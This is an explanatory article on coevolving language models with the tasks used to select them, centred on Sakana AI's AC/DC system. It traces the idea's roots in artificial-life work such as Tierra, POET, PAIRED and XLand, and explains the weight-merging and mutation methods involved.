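# Coevolving language models and tasks to discover new capabilities

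## What it means to evolve models and tasks together

Coevolving language models and tasks means developing a population of models and a supply of tasks together over many rounds. The models' results on the tasks determine which models survive and what the next tasks look like. The idea comes from evolutionary biology by way of artificial life, a field whose researchers try to reproduce lifelike processes in software. Its fullest application to language models is a system called AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities). Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) built it at the company Sakana AI and described it in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026.

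### Weights, training and rewards

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of general text. They then produce a fine-tuned model by training the base model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as worked mathematics problems or helpful replies to requests. A fine-tuned model that has learned to follow requests is called an instruction-tuned model. Several fine-tuned models can share one base, and these have the same internal layout and differ only in their weights.

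Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A reward is a number given to an answer during training, for instance 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training on a reward changes the model's weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely.

A model stops learning from a fixed reward once it has mastered the problems being scored. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an arithmetic problem, and three are right. Training can make those three more likely and the other five less likely. Once all eight are right, they receive the same reward, so there is no basis for reinforcing one over another. The same is true when a problem is far too hard and all eight attempts are wrong. Learning from a fixed dataset of text slows more gradually. As the model's predictions improve, the corrections to its weights shrink, and further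 passes mostly lead it to memorise the examples.

Developers usually deal with this by hand, collecting a new dataset or writing a new reward and then starting another run. Dai and colleagues want to replace this routine. Making the dataset larger may only postpone the problem. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that high-quality text may run out, and that a system meant to keep making discoveries will have to learn which data to learn from. Theirs is a position paper, so this is a forecast rather than an experimental result.

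The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), a post about testing systems that improve themselves, compares the problem to teaching a beginner. The teacher sets a level at which the pupil can make progress, keeps it fixed while the pupil improves, and raises it after the pupil has mastered it. If the test changed every day, nobody could tell whether a higher mark meant that the pupil had improved or that the test had become easier.

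### Populations, selection and coevolution

A cooking club can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose the club keeps a box of sixteen soup recipes. Every week the members write eight new ones, mostly by combining two old recipes and sometimes by changing a quantity. They cook all twenty-four and put sixteen back in the box. The recipes are a *population*. Combining and changing them is *variation*, and choosing which ones go back is *selection*. The box is an *archive*, the stored set that the club builds on.

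So far the club has judged every soup against one brief, a warming dish for winter. After some months the box holds sixteen good winter soups, all rather alike, and the members can no longer rank them by tasting. The club now starts a second box for briefs, such as a cold soup for July, a soup for someone who cannot eat onions, or a soup that takes ten minutes and one pan. When most of the recipes satisfy a brief, the members write a stricter one. When no recipe satisfies a new brief, they throw it out and restore the brief it came from. The recipes and briefs now undergo *coevolution*, in which two populations evolve and the members of each are selected by how they fare against the other population.

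The second box changes which recipes are worth keeping. A generally mediocre soup can be kept because it is the only one that satisfies the July brief, and it may later become half of a good answer to a brief nobody has written yet. Evolutionary researchers call an intermediate result like this a stepping stone. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, give the example of a precursor to wings. A conventional evolutionary program that selects for walking speed would discard the precursor because it does not improve walking speed.

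### Open-endedness

Coevolving the two populations is meant to achieve open-endedness, which is a process's capacity to keep producing things that are new and still learnable, with no fixed end point. The standard example is life on Earth. Stanley and colleagues describe natural evolution as something like a single run of a single algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. Evolutionary programs on computers have done nothing comparable. As of 2017, most of them ran for perhaps a couple of days before converging on a solution or getting stuck, and even those designed to diversify soon stopped finding new things.

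"New" and "learnable" need an observer, someone to whom a thing is new and who could learn from it. Hughes and colleagues make this exact. Their observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts (designs, programs, successive versions of a model) and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

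- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict further on.
- Learnability: for every T, and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Each condition excludes systems that the other allows. A television showing random static is learnable at first, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels stays novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and unsurprising to an alien that knows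 far more about flight.

Hughes and colleagues distinguish systems that stay open-ended indefinitely from those that do so only up to some time horizon. Their example of the second kind is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants and an automatic curriculum to choose among them. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the task space was not rich enough and the agent's neural network was too small. Adapting tasks to the learner therefore does not by itself keep a process open-ended indefinitely. An AC/DC run stops after a set number of rounds, so it can show open-endedness only up to that point.

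### An AC/DC run from start to finish

A run begins with at least three seed models, which are existing models fine-tuned from the same base model. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of openly available models, Dai and colleagues started with a general instruction-tuned model, a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, each with about seven billion weights. They ran the same procedure on two other generations of Qwen and on models from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

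The run also needs seed tasks. People wrote or selected four by hand: a question about the length of a circular queue, a request for a Python function that finds the first repeated character in a string, a multiple-choice law question about a fallen tree, and a school arithmetic problem about selling clips. Some runs leave out the Python task and start from the other three. The paper's main Qwen2.5 scores match those of a three-task run on most benchmarks.

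Each task in AC/DC is a small program containing the data for two versions of a question, a function that produces the instructions, and a function that marks the answer 1 or 0. For a question about how long an object takes to fall 45 metres, the marking function calculates the time and compares it with the answer. For an essay or a legal argument, it sends the answer and a list of criteria to another language model, which acts as the judge. The scientist model, a large language model that does not change during the run, writes nearly all these programs. In the standard set-up it is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is roughly ten times the size of the models being evolved. It first expands the few seed tasks into an initial pool, after which the run keeps at most 250 tasks active.

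The run lasts 50 generations. In each one, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws parents from the 16 active models and makes 8 offspring, by merging the weights of two parents and adding a little random variation.
2. It gives the offspring the active tasks and records which ones each of them solves. Answers may run to 512 tokens, a few hundred words.
3. It shows a judge model three answers from each new model and discards any model that produces gibberish, a common result of a bad merge.
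4. It picks at most 16 models from the old and new ones together. The highest scorer always stays, and the others earn their places largely by solving tasks that better models fail.

The program uses the tasks only to select which merged models survive. It never trains a model on them in the sense described above.

The tasks also change every fifth generation. The program picks an existing task as a parent and checks how many of the current models pass it. If the task is too easy, the program instructs the scientist model to write a harder related task, and if it is too difficult, an easier one. If the difficulty is suitable, the program asks for something different. It then looks up the three most similar tasks on record, and a judge model judges whether the new task is different enough from them to be interesting. The scientist model also attempts its own task, which exposes faulty code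 and unclear wording, and has up to three rounds to fix it. If none of the evolving models can solve the finished task, the program uses the parent task instead. It then tests the active models on the revised pool so that their records are comparable again. The pool stays fixed between revisions, which gives selection a steady target, as the Cambridge post recommends for pupils.

Before each revision, the program saves the active models to a historical archive, so a specialist remains available even if later generations displace it. Dai and colleagues report that a run takes about 324 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). It produced around 80 models and around 1,000 accepted tasks, with roughly another 1,000 tasks rejected. Finally, the program tests the archived models on all the accepted tasks and looks for the task force of 3 or 8 models that together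 solve the most.

### The claim, and what people still fix

Dai and colleagues claim that coevolution "can discover models with increasingly novel skills in a single run", and that the resulting groups answer a wider range of benchmark questions than comparison models do, "without any explicit benchmark optimization". The last phrase means that benchmark scores are not used to choose parents, survivors or the task force, and that the models are tested on the benchmarks only after the run ends. Earlier work on evolutionary merging selected models by their benchmark results. The run is not entirely separate from the benchmarks, though, because the arithmetic seed task about clips comes from the training set of GSM8K, one of the benchmarks used to test the finished models.

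People decide much of an AC/DC run before it starts, even though the run has no fixed dataset or reward. The published code, Sakana AI's *AC/DC*, requires the user to supply the seed models and to run two other models: a scientist model and one that measures how similar two tasks are. The seed tasks and a long configuration come with the code.

The seed models matter most, since merging can only work with what is in their weights. Dai and colleagues say that the seed models' abilities limit what a run can find, and that some combinations merge badly, as their Llama models did. The seed tasks also affect the results. When they included the Python task, the eight-model task force did better on a coding benchmark and worse on general knowledge.

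Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that the scientist model limits the supply of tasks. It never learns, so every task must be one that this unchanging model can devise and write correctly. It also judges answers to tasks that code cannot mark, so the evolving models must meet its standard for a good legal argument, for example.

People wrote the prompts, the standing instructions that the scientist model works from. These include a list of ways to make a task harder, such as adding reasoning steps or demanding more precision. The number of tasks produced depends on such details. When Dai and colleagues switched to a much larger scientist model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, without changing the prompts or settings, they got 555 tasks, compared with over 1,000 from the smaller model, because the larger model often reached the length limit before it had finished writing a task. People also decided what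 the filters should count as gibberish, that unsolvable tasks should be removed, and that a new task must differ from its three nearest neighbours.

The system still has a reward. Dai and colleagues list "No Explicit Fitness Function" among its properties, but they explain in the same entry that the share of tasks a model passes counts in selection. The set of tasks changes during a run, while the rule that passing more of them is better stays the same from the first generation to the fiftieth.

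## From artificial life to paired agents and environments

Most of AC/DC's parts are older than large language models. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computation (the use of simulated evolution to solve problems) have built systems in which the problems change along with the programs that solve them. These programs sorted lists, navigated mazes and controlled simulated robots walking over obstacles. The researchers met many of the difficulties that also arise in a coevolving population of language models, and AC/DC uses several of their solutions.

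### Self-copying programs and evolving tests

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which short computer programs copied themselves with occasional errors. Ray set no task and gave no scores. The programs competed for processor time and memory, and those that copied themselves fastest left the most descendants. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so selection favoured them. *Evolving Parallel Computation*, a later report on the system, describes runs that start from an eighty-byte ancestor and can end with independent self-copiers of twenty-two bytes.

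Tierra also produced parasites, very small programs that ran their neighbours' code. Hosts that resisted parasites then had an advantage, as did parasites that got round the resistance. The programs became part of one another's environment, although Ray had not designed this contest. But Tierra runs eventually stop producing anything new, and researchers who later applied statistical measures of innovation to a similar world found no sign of open-ended evolution.

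Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, put parasites to practical use in designing sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. Three comparisons will sort any list of three numbers: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, the network still sorts four of the six possible orders, failing only when the smallest number comes last.

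Hillis wanted short networks that could sort lists of sixteen numbers. At first he scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted. Evolution soon produced networks that sorted most of the lists, so most lists no longer separated good networks from bad ones. The population also got stuck at local optima, designs that no small change improves even though better ones exist.

Hillis then let the test lists evolve as well. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* gives the scoring rule for such systems, in which a solver's score is proportional to the number of tests it passes and a test's score to the number of solvers that fail it. In the three-number example, lists with the smallest number last would multiply until networks that had the missing comparison replaced those that lacked it. Coevolution beat ordinary evolution on the sixteen-number problem, and Hillis's best network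 used only one more comparison than the best one then known.

### Cycling, disengagement and mediocre stability

Later researchers hoped that such contests would become arms races, with each side improving in response to the other. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) credit coevolution with several impressive successes but list three common ways it goes wrong.

Cycling is the easiest to show. Suppose two populations play rock-paper-scissors against each other, and the losing population always switches to the move that beats the winner's.

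| Step | Change | A plays | B plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | rock | scissors |
| 1 | B changes to beat rock | rock | paper |
| 2 | A changes to beat paper | scissors | paper |
| 3 | B changes to beat scissors | scissors | rock |
| 4 | A changes to beat rock | paper | rock |
| 5 | B changes to beat paper | paper | scissors |
| 6 | A changes to beat scissors | rock | scissors |

Every change turned a loss into a win, yet after six changes both populations were back where they started. A graph of either side's results against its current opponent would show three improvements and no lasting progress. Keeping a collection of past opponents and testing new players against all of them reveals this kind of forgetting.

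Disengagement happens when one side gets so far ahead that selection can no longer tell better individuals from worse ones. If every test list defeats every network, all the networks score zero and there is no reason to prefer one as a parent. Selection also fails when every network passes every test. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) borrows a remedy from biology, where a parasite that kills all its hosts does badly. It reduces the virulence of the tests, so that a test no longer gets the highest score by defeating every solver. This worked in a simple model, and experiments with sorting networks suggested that it could help on practical problems too.

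In a mediocre stable state, the two sides settle into poor play that neither has a reason to change. For example, two chess players who know only one dull opening may draw with each other for years. Either might become stronger by learning sharper openings, but would lose games while learning them, so selection based only on results would eliminate a player who tried.

### Inventing a task without forgetting the others

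Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed an algorithm whose rules exclude forgetting. PowerPlay trains a single solver, where Hillis had a population. It searches for a pair consisting of a new task and a change to the solver, and accepts the pair only after showing that:

- the old solver cannot solve the new task;
- the changed solver can;
- the changed solver still solves every task accepted earlier.

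In PowerPlay, if Tᵢ is the task accepted in round i and sᵢ is the solver after that round, then sᵢ solves all of T₁ to Tᵢ, while sᵢ₋₁ fails on Tᵢ. In the rock-paper-scissors table, population A can beat scissors at the start but not after step 2. If "beat scissors" were an accepted task, PowerPlay would reject the change that removed this ability.

The program takes the first pair that it finds and verifies, which favours tasks that are simple to state and quick to check. Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and a solver together can be easier than searching for a solver alone, because the program can choose a task just beyond what the solver can already do. A task may also be to solve an old task with less time or memory. Early tasks can be trivial, such as copying an input to the output, but they stop qualifying once the solver has learned them.

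*First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tried the method on a recurrent neural network, whose earlier activity feeds back into its later activity. The network kept adding solutions to problems of its own invention and often reused parts of earlier solutions. To guarantee that it forgets nothing, the program may spend much of its time re-testing old skills. The three conditions also do not ensure that a task is useful, though Schmidhuber hoped that self-invented skills would later help with problems set by people, as play seems to help infants.

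### The argument against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley argued that the objective itself causes the trouble. They call a problem deceptive when following the score leads a search away from the solution. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer has to push inward first, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. A maze can be deceptive in the same way. If the score is closeness to the exit, evolution may favour robots that drive into a dead end right beside it and discard those that start along the longer route that leads out.

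Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and selects robots for ending up somewhere new. It measures the novelty of a robot x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour among the current population and an archive of earlier ones. In the maze, the behaviour is the place where the robot stops. Robots that crowd into the same dead end therefore score poorly, and a robot that turns an unexplored corner scores well.

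Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search produced robots that reached the exit in significantly fewer trials than selecting robots for how close they got to it. In a separate test with a simulated two-legged walker, novelty search evolved controllers that walked significantly further than those selected for walking. They conclude more generally that the more ambitious the goal, the less its intermediate steps resemble it, and the more likely a score based on the goal is to mislead. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, repeats an example from Stanley and Lehman about breeding bacteria for intelligence by giving them IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail, so the test would give no basis for choosing which to keep. Clune adds that the microwave oven came from radar research, not from building ever faster cookers.

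One reply is that the maze suits novelty search unusually well. It has a limited number of places, so a population of robots that keeps reaching new ones will probably find the exit. Someone also had to choose to measure novelty by where the robots stopped. With a worse choice, the search could keep finding new behaviours without making useful progress. Clune, who agrees with much of the argument, thinks that rewarding novelty alone is unlikely to reproduce anything like the history of life, because organisms also compete to be good at living in their niche. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is no panacea, and they cite researchers who think that the importance of deception has been exaggerated. Objectives have also worked on hard problems such as Go, which programs have mastered by playing against themselves and being rewarded for winning. The experiments show that rewarding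 a sensible-looking score can make the goal harder to reach, but they don't show how often this happens.

### From a pass mark to a walking course

A minimal criterion is a middle course between selecting organisms by score and having no standard. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe it as the least an organism must do before it may reproduce. Every organism that meets the criterion may reproduce, however narrowly it passes.

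*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steered a robot through them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them, with no score to maximise and no archive of past behaviour. A 2020 version added a resource limit, which capped how many networks could qualify by solving the same maze. Without this limit, most of the networks could qualify by solving one easy maze.

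AC/DC's filters against gibberish and unsolvable tasks are minimal criteria too, and Dai and colleagues name Brant and Stanley as their inspiration for both.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, saw two weaknesses in the maze experiment. Once a network had solved a maze, nothing pushed it to improve its solution. And a new maze slightly too hard for every current network disappeared at once, even if one of them could have learned it with a little practice. AC/DC also has the second weakness, since it drops an unsolved task even if one of its models came close.

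POET pairs each environment with its own agent. Each environment is a two-dimensional obstacle course described by numbers for stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. The agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A run starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations.

The program improves each walker on its own course by trying 512 slightly altered copies of its network and moving the network's weights towards the copies that did better. It also tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. From time to time it makes new courses by randomly changing old ones whose walkers have scored at least 200, where 230 counts as a full solution. It keeps a new course only if the walker assigned to it scores between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are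 too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the most unusual ones. Up to 20 courses are active at once, and the program removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

A walker that gets halfway along a course has not solved it, but its partial score shows that training there may be worthwhile.

Each of the main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. Training walkers on a preset series of gradually harder courses, with the same amount of computation as POET, worked better but could not reach POET's harder courses.

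These comparisons favour POET because Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from among those POET had already solved, and they say POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. Their test of transfer between courses is cleaner. They ran POET three more times without transfer, and these runs solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

One case shows why transfer helps. A walker on flat ground, where it had no need to stand up, had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it gradually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker moved back to the flat course and replaced the croucher. It eventually scored 349 there, while the original, trained for just as long, reached 309.

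POET can run out of harder courses because its gaps and stumps have a maximum size and its walker has a fixed body. A successor, Enhanced POET, allowed more varied terrain and introduced a way to measure continuing innovation.

### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Clune, a senior author of POET, regards it as a first step towards an AI-generating algorithm, a program that starts from little and learns as much as possible for itself. He observes that most AI researchers instead look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and leave for later the enormous job of combining perhaps hundreds of them. An AI-generating algorithm would have to search for good network designs, learn better ways of learning, and generate the environments to learn in. Clune thinks the last is the hardest and least studied. AC/DC attempts to generate environments, with models that people designed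 and originally trained.

Clune gives two main reasons for expecting this to work. First, researchers in computer vision spent decades writing rules by hand for detecting edges and textures, but from about 2012 systems that learned their own rules did better. Second, natural evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced human intelligence. He adds that the environment has to change as well as the opponents, since no amount of practice at Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry.

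Evolution shows only that such a process can succeed given a planet and billions of years. Clune accepts that it took an unfathomable amount of computation, and that nobody knows whether a version using less computation would keep the essential ingredients. Evolution on Earth also provides little evidence about how often the process succeeds, because it is a single case, and nobody would be here to ask the question if it had failed to produce intelligence.

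The history of machine learning also supports another route, training on huge fixed datasets. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) point out in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that large language models gained their breadth this way, without any exploration. They expect this to leave lasting blind spots and, like Clune, want systems that seek out new things to learn. But capable language models were built without an environment generator, and AC/DC needs several of them before it can begin. Clune thought his route was more likely to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

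He also left a technical question open: what should the reward be for the program that makes the environments?

### Regret as a reward for the task-setter

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed an answer called regret. Their system, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. An adversary builds mazes by placing walls, a start and a goal. Two other networks, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to get through each maze. For a maze θ, with U for the reward earned, π^A for the antagonist's behaviour and π^P for the protagonist's,

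Regret(θ) = U_θ(π^A) − U_θ(π^P).

The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Suppose that reaching the goal quickly earns close to 1 and failing earns 0:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to go round | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long winding path | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

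The adversary gets the highest reward from the maze with one wall, which is the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. Once the protagonist learns to go around a wall, the regret in that maze falls, and the adversary does better by choosing the maze with the winding path. Minimax training, a simpler scheme, rewards the adversary whenever the protagonist does badly. The adversary can then maximize its reward by walling off the goal, which teaches the protagonist nothing.

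Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly make their best response, the protagonist's behaviour minimises its worst possible regret. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, however. Because the antagonist is only another learner, a maze that neither it nor the protagonist can solve produces no regret, whether or not a solution exists. Disengagement can therefore return if the two learners have the same weaknesses.

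On mazes designed by people, which none of the networks had seen, PAIRED's protagonist solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained with minimax solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on randomly placed obstacles solved neither. The protagonist still failed most of the time, but only PAIRED had produced training mazes that kept getting harder while remaining solvable.

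Dennis and colleagues criticise POET for wasting computation on courses that it throws away and for relying on thresholds that people set. But their experiments do not settle which method is better, because they used a stand-in for POET, a population of adversaries rewarded for making agents fail. POET itself changes its courses at random and rejects those that are too hard.

### XLand and the choice of training tasks

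*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) kept thresholds but let them evolve. It introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world and the forerunner of the one used for AdA. An XLand task combines a landscape, the behaviour of the other players, and a goal for each player. Goals join simple relations with "and" and "or", as in "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere". Hide and seek needs only one relation for each side, since the seeker must see the hider and the hider must stay unseen.

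Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent. Before training the agent on a task, the program runs the task ten times with the agent and ten times with a control that acts at random. It accepts the task if the agent rarely gets a high score but reliably does better than the control, and the control does poorly. The last check removes tasks that reward almost any movement.

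The program trains several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds for these checks. When one agent is at least as good as another on every summary score used to compare them, and better on at least one, a copy of it replaces the other. The copy has the same weights but slightly altered thresholds. The criteria for a suitable task therefore evolve along with the agents.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations in this way, each starting by imitating the best agent from the previous generation. The first two generations also practised achieving a goal and then undoing it, which taught them to move objects around. The researchers measured participation, the share of unseen test tasks on which an agent earned any reward, and compared the agent's scores with a reference level from earlier agents. They focused on the tenth percentile, the score that an agent reaches or exceeds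 on about 90% of tasks, because an average can hide complete failures.

| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Tenth-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve. It also coped with versions of hide and seek and capture the flag the researchers had kept out of its training. In a separate experiment on early training, agents with both the task filter and the do-and-undo practice reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either reduced participation considerably, and agents with neither learned nothing useful.

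XLand gives the strongest evidence among these systems that choosing tasks to fit the learner produces broad ability, because its test set was large, fixed and separate from training. However, its tasks are all built from a short list of relations, such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. Jiang and colleagues note more generally that a simulator with adjustable settings can span a vast number of tasks, but agents trained in it can learn only from what its designers made it able to simulate. In AC/DC, the scientist model similarly limits what can be learned.

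## How new models are made from old ones

Unlike POET, which improved its walkers by training them, AC/DC does no training, so it has to make every new model by arithmetic on the weights of existing ones. Crossover mixes the weights of two parents, and mutation then makes a small random change to the result. These two operations limit which models a run can produce, whatever tasks the scientist model writes.

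### Crossover

A task vector is the list of differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.4. AC/DC makes a child by adding a share of each parent's task vector to the base model:

θ_child = θ_base + a·τ₁ + (1 − a)·τ₂

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the parents' task vectors. The program draws a new random number a for each child and uses it for every weight.

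Take a single weight that is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in one parent and 0.8 in the other. The task-vector entries are 0.4 and −0.2. With a = 0.4, the child's weight is

1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 1.04.

Mixing the parents directly gives the same answer: 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.04. The two shares add up to one, so the base model cancels out and the child is a weighted average of its parents.

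To get a, the program draws two numbers, ω₁ and ω₂, from the same bell curve and divides the first by their sum. If exactly one is negative, the child's weight falls outside the range between its parents' weights. For example, draws of 1.2 and −0.2 give a = 1.2 and a weight of 1.52, higher than either parent's. The rule comes from CycleQD, an earlier Sakana AI system described in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024).

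In CycleQD, a child practically never falls outside its parents' range. The bell curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so *a* nearly always lies between 0.47 and 0.53, and each child is close to an even blend. Dai and colleagues set the standard deviation to 0.5. If they kept the mean at 1, about 4% of children would fall outside the range, and the rest would be much more uneven mixtures than CycleQD's.

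### Mutation

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part picks out one direction in the input, sends it to one direction in the output, and multiplies it by a strength called the singular value. In symbols, W = UΣVᵀ, where W is the matrix, U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds the singular values, largest first.

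AC/DC's mutation adds random noise to the 256 largest strengths (singular values) in each matrix, keeps the directions unchanged, and rebuilds the matrix. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 1). If the noise is +0.2 and −0.1, the rows become (3.2, 0) and (0, 0.9), and the output becomes (3.2, 0.9). The zeros don't change, so the two directions stay separate. Adding noise to every entry would probably have made the zeros nonzero and mixed the directions.

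In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this ties the changes in about 16.8 million weights to only 256 random numbers. Both Dai's group and Kuroki's argue that independent noise in every weight allows too much freedom. In tests on coding, database and operating-system tasks, Kuroki's system averaged 49.4 without mutation, 48.5 with noise in every weight, and 51.7 with a mutation based on singular values. Kuroki's group gives no error ranges, so the 0.9-point drop is weak evidence that ordinary noise lowers scores. But *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) left mutation out of its language-model experiments because random changes do not work well on large models.

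The gain to 51.7 does not transfer directly to AC/DC. CycleQD decomposes the task vector, so its mutation rescales only what fine-tuning changed, whereas AC/DC decomposes the whole weight matrix, including everything the base model learned. When Dai and colleagues removed mutation from AC/DC, the share of benchmark questions that at least one member of the task force could answer still fell by just over one percentage point.

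### Why two numbers describe every unmutated descendant

Crossover alone can reach surprisingly few models. Suppose a run starts from three seeds with weights S₁, S₂ and S₃, and write each model as a recipe, the share it takes from each seed. The first seed's recipe is (1, 0, 0). If one parent has the recipe (p₁, p₂, p₃) and the other has (q₁, q₂, q₃), the child's share of seed i is

a·pᵢ + (1 − a)·qᵢ.

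When each parent's shares add up to 1, the child's add up to a + (1 − a), which is also 1. The seeds' recipes meet this condition, so every later recipe does too. Any descendant, however remote, can therefore be written as

x·S₁ + y·S₂ + (1 − x − y)·S₃,

and the two numbers x and y describe it completely. A short family line shows how the shares change:

| Model | General seed | Maths seed | Coding seed |
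|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the maths and coding seeds, a = 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Child of the general seed and the model above, a = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Child of the model above and the maths seed, a = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A model with seven billion weights is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions. The three seeds are the corners of a triangle in that space, and their unmutated descendants all lie in the plane that contains it. Values of a below 0 or above 1 can take a child outside the triangle but not out of the plane. Kuroki and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in CycleQD, where crossover alone effectively searches for the best linear combination of the experts.

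Without mutation, someone could search the triangle by testing every recipe instead of using evolution. If every share is a multiple of 5%, there are 231 possible recipes, fewer than the 400 children made in a run of 50 generations with 8 offspring each. The evolving tasks would still help to decide which recipes to keep.

A small space of recipes can nevertheless contain very different behaviour, because a network's output is not a weighted average of its parents' outputs. Signals pass through many layers, and the effects of the layers multiply. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v:

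| Network | u | v | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Their average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each parent has one working layer and one that blocks the signal. Their child has two working layers and passes the signal through, which neither parent could do.

Something similar happens in full-sized models. Kuroki and colleagues fine-tuned three experts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one each for coding, databases and operating systems. The best of them solved 30.4% of the operating-system tasks. A model made by averaging the three task vectors equally, which puts it at the centre of the triangle, solved 42.6%. Behaviour in the plane clearly isn't limited to blends of what the seeds do, though it is harder to say how far such gains count as new skills.

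In AC/DC, only mutation can produce a model outside the plane of seed mixtures. If a mutated model becomes a parent, its children inherit part of the change, so each mutation can add a new direction for later crossovers to mix. But if the mutated model and its descendants are repeatedly crossed with unmutated models in equal shares, only a sixteenth of the original change is left after four generations.

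### From hand-made recipes to evolved populations

People merged models by hand long before AC/DC. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes a community of enthusiasts whose merged models dominated a public leaderboard, although many people regarded merging as something like alchemy. Simple averaging often failed because the changes in different models cancelled each other out.

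Two of the enthusiasts' remedies edit the task vectors before mixing them. TIES-Merging discards very small changes, finds the overall direction of the remaining changes to each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three models changed a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, plain averaging gives about +0.13, while TIES-Merging drops the −0.4 and gives +0.4. DARE sets a random part of each task vector to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. For example, if it removes half the changes, it doubles the others.

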